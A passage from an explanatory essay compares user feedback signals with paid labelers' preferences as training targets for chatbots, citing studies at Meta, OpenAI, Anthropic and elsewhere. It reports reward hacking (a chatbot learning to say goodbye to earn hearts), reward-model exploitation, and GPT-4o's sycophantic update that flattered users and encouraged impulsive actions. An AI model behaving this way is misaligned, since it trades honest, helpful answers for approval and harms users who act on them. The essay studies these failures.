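Developers who chose the upper suggestion may still have thought about it. They took a median of 6 seconds to accept it, which is too long for a reflex, and 9 seconds to accept the lower one. Many may have read the upper suggestion, found it good enough and returned to work. That is sensible for someone with a job to finish, but it makes the choice weak evidence of which suggestion was better. Paid labelers have less reason to stop at the first acceptable answer, since their job is to compare both.

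Companies also have fewer ways to check users than to check labelers. They can't easily add golden questions to someone's private conversation or ask the person to judge the same pair again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a check that requires no extra questions. The company generates the two responses with models of unequal quality and records how often each user picks the stronger model's response.

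Let μ be the probability that an attentive user prefers the stronger model's response, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (full attention). The user then picks the stronger model's response with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it in about 27. Someone who always chooses the upper response would pick the stronger model in about 25 if the order is random, so the method would also detect this habit.

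The company doesn't know in advance how attentive each user is, so Cai and Li estimate this with expectation-maximization. They start with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users, then use that guess and each user's votes to calculate how likely the user is to have each level of attentiveness. They revise the guess to fit these results and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing.

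For example, suppose 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest have an attentiveness of 0.2, with μ still at 74%. A user who picked the stronger model 35 times out of 50 is then about 97% likely to be attentive, while one who picked it 30 times is only 38% likely. The company can discard the votes of users who seem inattentive and train on the rest.

Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated users, using a reward model's choices to represent attentive people and random choices to represent inattention. They simulated 400 users making 50 comparisons each, then trained a model on the votes of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In the four main tests, this model's win rate against the untrained version was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on every vote.

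The models that write the two responses must differ in quality. If they are equally good, μ is 50% and everyone picks each model half the time, however carefully they read. In a simulation with two identical models, filtering did not improve the win rate. But if the difference is large, the company regularly shows users a poor response, and Cai and Li cite earlier work suggesting that very weak alternatives can make training less effective.

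A more serious problem is that unusual tastes can look like inattention. If μ is 60%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. So does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 if μ is 100%. Cai and Li avoid this ambiguity in their main analysis by assuming μ is known and the same for everyone. In practice, a careful user who likes brief answers might often choose the weaker model because it writes less, and the filter would then discard their votes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their requests into account, which would help if people with similar requests had similar tastes.

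They also suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineters or language experts. This would bring outside judges back into a method meant to learn from users, and if their tastes differed from users', the filter could misidentify who was careless. Even without that bias, a μ of 74% estimated from 50 expert judgments would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

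The method also needs many votes from each person. Copilot Arena averaged about seven per user, and most of Showdown's participants cast three or fewer. Over seven comparisons, the attentive user in the example would pick the stronger model about five times and the inattentive one about four, a difference too small to tell them apart. A company could instead filter individual votes, as Mittal and colleagues did by keeping only those for the lower suggestion. Cai and Li propose letting attentiveness vary between comparisons, because the same person may read a short answer carefully and skim a long one.

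## What people do with deployed products

In-use comparisons still interrupt people to ask which response they prefer. Deployed products also record what people do unprompted, such as giving a thumbs-up, sending another message or coming back the next week. These user signals come from people making their own requests, and large companies collect millions of them. The live traffic in the Google search study was one such source.

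User signals differ in how much the user gives up to produce them. Returning to a product takes time that could have gone to something else. A thumbs-up takes one tap and changes nothing for the user, so it has hardly more consequences than a labeler's choice.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these reactions could help train the chatbot.

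The team first compared how well Love reactions, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether new users would return, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day Love reactions went with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

Odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning. If 30% of new users return, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Raising them by 8% gives 0.46, or a return rate of 31.6%. A user who loved one response in ten would therefore be only slightly more likely to return than one who loved none.

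The analysis controlled for how many requests people made on their first day and how often they asked for images, among other things, but it can't show that better responses brought anyone back. People who are enthusiastic about chatbots may give hearts freely and return whatever the responses are like.

#### A model of who will leave a heart

Han and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a Love reaction. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the response, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, they added enough to make up 10% of the examples.

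Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, the Love model learns from one response at a time, and every response without a heart counts as a negative example, even if the user liked it. This matters if some kinds of good response attract more hearts than others. Leaving aside hearts from dissatisfied users, the share of responses that receive one is

(share of users who are satisfied) × (share of satisfied users who react)

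Suppose a warm answer satisfies 50% of users, and 0.2% of those leave a heart. A plain answer satisfies 80%, and 0.1% of those leave a heart. The warm answer gets 1,000 hearts per million responses and the plain one 800, although the plain one satisfied many more users.

Given one response that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the Love model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

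#### What the live tests gained and lost

The team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the Love model had. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which the team had trained on annotators' comparisons. Each version then answered at least a million requests from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on the Love model | Change in Love reactions | Average helpfulness reward | Safety violations on test requests | Responses containing "bye" |
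|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals assume that requests are independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

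Responses became more cheerful without becoming longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the heaviest weight also began saying goodbye for no reason, in one case several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and responses containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a superficial feature instead of a better response.

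The goodbyes account for little of the gain, however. If a "bye" doubles a response's chance of a heart, raising the share of responses with a "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% gain probably came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little here because only differences between rewards matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 implies that about 56% of the time, labelers would prefer the original version's response to one from the version that earned the most hearts.

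This is not clear evidence of a labeler-user gap. The team found that the Love and helpfulness scores generally rose and fell together, and attributed the trade-off to limited training effort, since effort spent on one goal leaves less for another. The live tests counted only hearts, so they can't show whether users who left none found the responses less helpful.

### Annotators' preferences and user signals for the same product

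Meta also has AI characters that people chat with for entertainment and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved them over 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict five user signals: another message within ten minutes, a Love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback.

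In a small study, the team used both kinds of model to compare versions of the chatbot. The models that predicted whether a user would send another message or give a thumbs-up produced win rates similar to those from the model of annotators' preferences, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. This suggests that labelers and users would rank successive versions of the same product similarly.

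But the study compared models' predictions, not people's choices. The models all started from Meta's Llama 3.1, so they could share biases that neither annotators nor users have. As with leaderboards, win rates can also be similar despite frequent disagreement about individual replies.

In live tests with users, seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Annotators' choices supplied the main reward, so they probably captured something that users responded to. But new features such as image generation also contributed, and annotators were told to judge how engaging a reply was, which is close to what the live tests measured.

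#### Why the signals made poor training targets

Despite the similar win rates, Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct optimization. They found four problems.

Feedback often comes late. Suppose a parent asks an assistant to plan a trip to Lisbon, and the assistant first asks how old the child is. The parent gives a thumbs-up to the finished plan but not to the question. A model trained on these reactions would score the question poorly and favor giving a long answer immediately, even if the plan was good because of the question.

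Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery, thanks and good wishes are common. The signal model then learns to reward flattery, much as the Love model learned to reward goodbyes.

A third problem is that the share of reactions that are positive differs between tasks. Suppose 90% of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60% of reactions to images, and the two tasks receive equal numbers of reactions. A model that recognized only the task, and nothing about the quality of the response, would correctly rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of the Love model's 85% could have come from recognizing the kind of conversation in the same way, because Love reactions are concentrated in a few kinds.

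Earlier turns can have a similar effect. A user who has enjoyed the conversation may give a mediocre reply a thumbs-up, while a frustrated user may not give one to a good reply. The signal models relied too much on the mood of the earlier conversation and too little on the latest response.

Comparing two responses avoids the effects of task and mood because both follow the same conversation. Labelers' comparisons and in-use comparisons both have this advantage over thumbs and hearts.

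Different user signals can also favor opposite behavior. Training on Love reactions rewarded Meta AI for ending conversations, and both versions trained this way asked about half as many follow-up questions. A model that predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes would favor replies that keep the conversation going, though that message may be a complaint that the first answer was wrong.

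Nie and colleagues ended up using the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help choose training examples. They generated several replies to a request, scored them, and trained on the best one if its score was high enough.

Annotators' preferences were not a safe training target either. For version 12, the reward model preferred the new replies in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% based on internal testing. In the live test, use of the characters was 2.9% lower. The team concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and now treats win rates above 65% as a warning. User behavior was therefore useful for checking the result of training, even though the team considered it a poor training target.

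### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has trained a model using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but had to reverse the update within days. It finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on these ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data.

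Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

An added signal can have this effect even when it has less weight than the main signal. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid reply on the main signal and 2 points higher on predicted thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for thumbs, the flattering reply loses by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

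Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. Its live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results suggested that these users liked the new model. Results on fixed datasets also generally looked good.

Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who talked with each new model before release. OpenAI said they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

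In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), The New York Times reported that users in the live test were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had created a channel to discuss its sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly raised the problem during hands-on testing.

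Users began complaining as soon as the update came out. When one of them jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it described the resulting responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

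Hired judges had noticed a problem that thumbs ratings and return visits did not reveal. But these judges were OpenAI's own designers, who knew its written principles for how models should behave well, and their work differed from ordinary preference annotation. Talking with one model at length can reveal a habit that is hard to see in a single pair of responses. Labelers comparing one flattering reply with one candid reply might have missed the problem, or preferred the flattery themselves.

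Users noticed the problem too, but reported it in complaints instead of ratings. Complaints are also selective, so the loudest critics may not have represented the average user. The test results and the complaints could both have reflected what people sincerely felt, since a compliment that is pleasant at first may become irritating with repetition. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

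### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Votes on public websites also show what people respond to. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. To reduce the advantage of popular questions, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels by votes.

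A language model scored the answers on logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readability, rhetoric and memorable phrasing). On a 100-question sample, its scores closely matched those of two human annotators. The table shows how these scores correlate with vote level for about 900 questions with one human answer at each level.

| Type of question | Logic | Affect | Expression |
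|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Objective | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

More explicit reasoning was associated with slightly fewer votes, while feeling and especially expression were associated with more. All of these relationships are weak. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank (0.22²), so the votes depended mostly on other factors.

When the researchers asked language models to write answers for higher levels of votes, the models added much more explicit reasoning. The team then developed a method that removes and rewrites over-explained passages in an AI answer while keeping its position and facts. They paid 100 university students, all regular users of question-and-answer or discussion sites, to compare AI answers with real ones. For each pair, the students chose which answer they would prefer to like or endorse and which looked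 more human.

A majority of paid annotators preferred the revised AI answer in 67.4% of 132 pairs, but judged it the more human-looking answer in only 31.1%. A majority preferred the unrevised AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs. This at first looks like a gap between labelers and users, because voters slightly favored answers with less explicit reasoning, while paid annotators preferred AI answers that contained a lot of it.

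The evidence for a gap is only indirect, because voters chose among human answers while annotators compared a human answer with an AI one. The annotators may have liked the AI answers because they were clear or complete, and voters might have liked them for the same reasons. Removing some of the explicit reasoning also appeared to make the AI answers more popular with annotators, as the votes would suggest. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap (59% to 75% for revised answers and 52% to 68% for unrevised ones), so this difference could be due to chance.

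The real answers in the benchmark came equally from all four vote levels, so an AI answer could win against one that voters had also ranked low. A more direct test would have annotators choose between two human answers to the same question and compare their choices with the votes.

Votes are also an imperfect record of users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that votes depend on when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how prominently the site displayed it. Most voters are readers who didn't ask the question, and they give up nothing by voting. Someone may upvote a witty answer about mortgages but follow the advice in a dull one.

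### Approval now and regret later

People can also approve of a response they later regret following. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. One example is an assistant writing every message a person sends to a romantic partner.

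Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when the transcript showed that people had probably been harmed by acting on the assistant's advice or adopting its value judgments in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said afterwards that the words weren't really theirs.

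Part of this difference arises because the researchers looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify harm. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type, a high risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

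Ratings remained above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. Asking for a second rating later, as in the shopping experiment with hindsight, would help only if users had discovered the mistake by then.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite harmful dependence, generated 32 responses to each, and scored the responses with the model. Selecting the highest-scoring responses did not substantially change the share that encouraged dependence.

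The preference model therefore did not show the strong tilt found in users' ratings, but it offered little protection either. The requests were artificial, and the classifier sometimes labeled seemingly equivalent responses differently. Modern training also often includes synthetic data, so the result may not reflect labelers' judgment alone.

### Which side to trust

User behavior is evidence from people with a real need, but it does not necessarily show what is good for them or what they would endorse on reflection. If labelers reject a response that users reward, either group could be wrong. In both the Google search study and the GPT-4o case, it took a third source of evidence to suggest which. The people who had made the Google searches agreed with the live traffic, which suggests that the outside judges had misjudged Google's proposed change. With GPT-4o, public complaints supported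 the expert testers against the live test.

Return visits are also an unreliable measure of satisfaction, although they take more effort than a thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since people who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. In either case, a developer would be wrong to count their frequent visits as satisfaction.

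Even users who have had time to reflect may want different things. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and handled signs of mental illness better. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. A labeler who marks the warmer of two responses as better may be reporting what those users want, but choosing wrongly for someone who will regret following that response.
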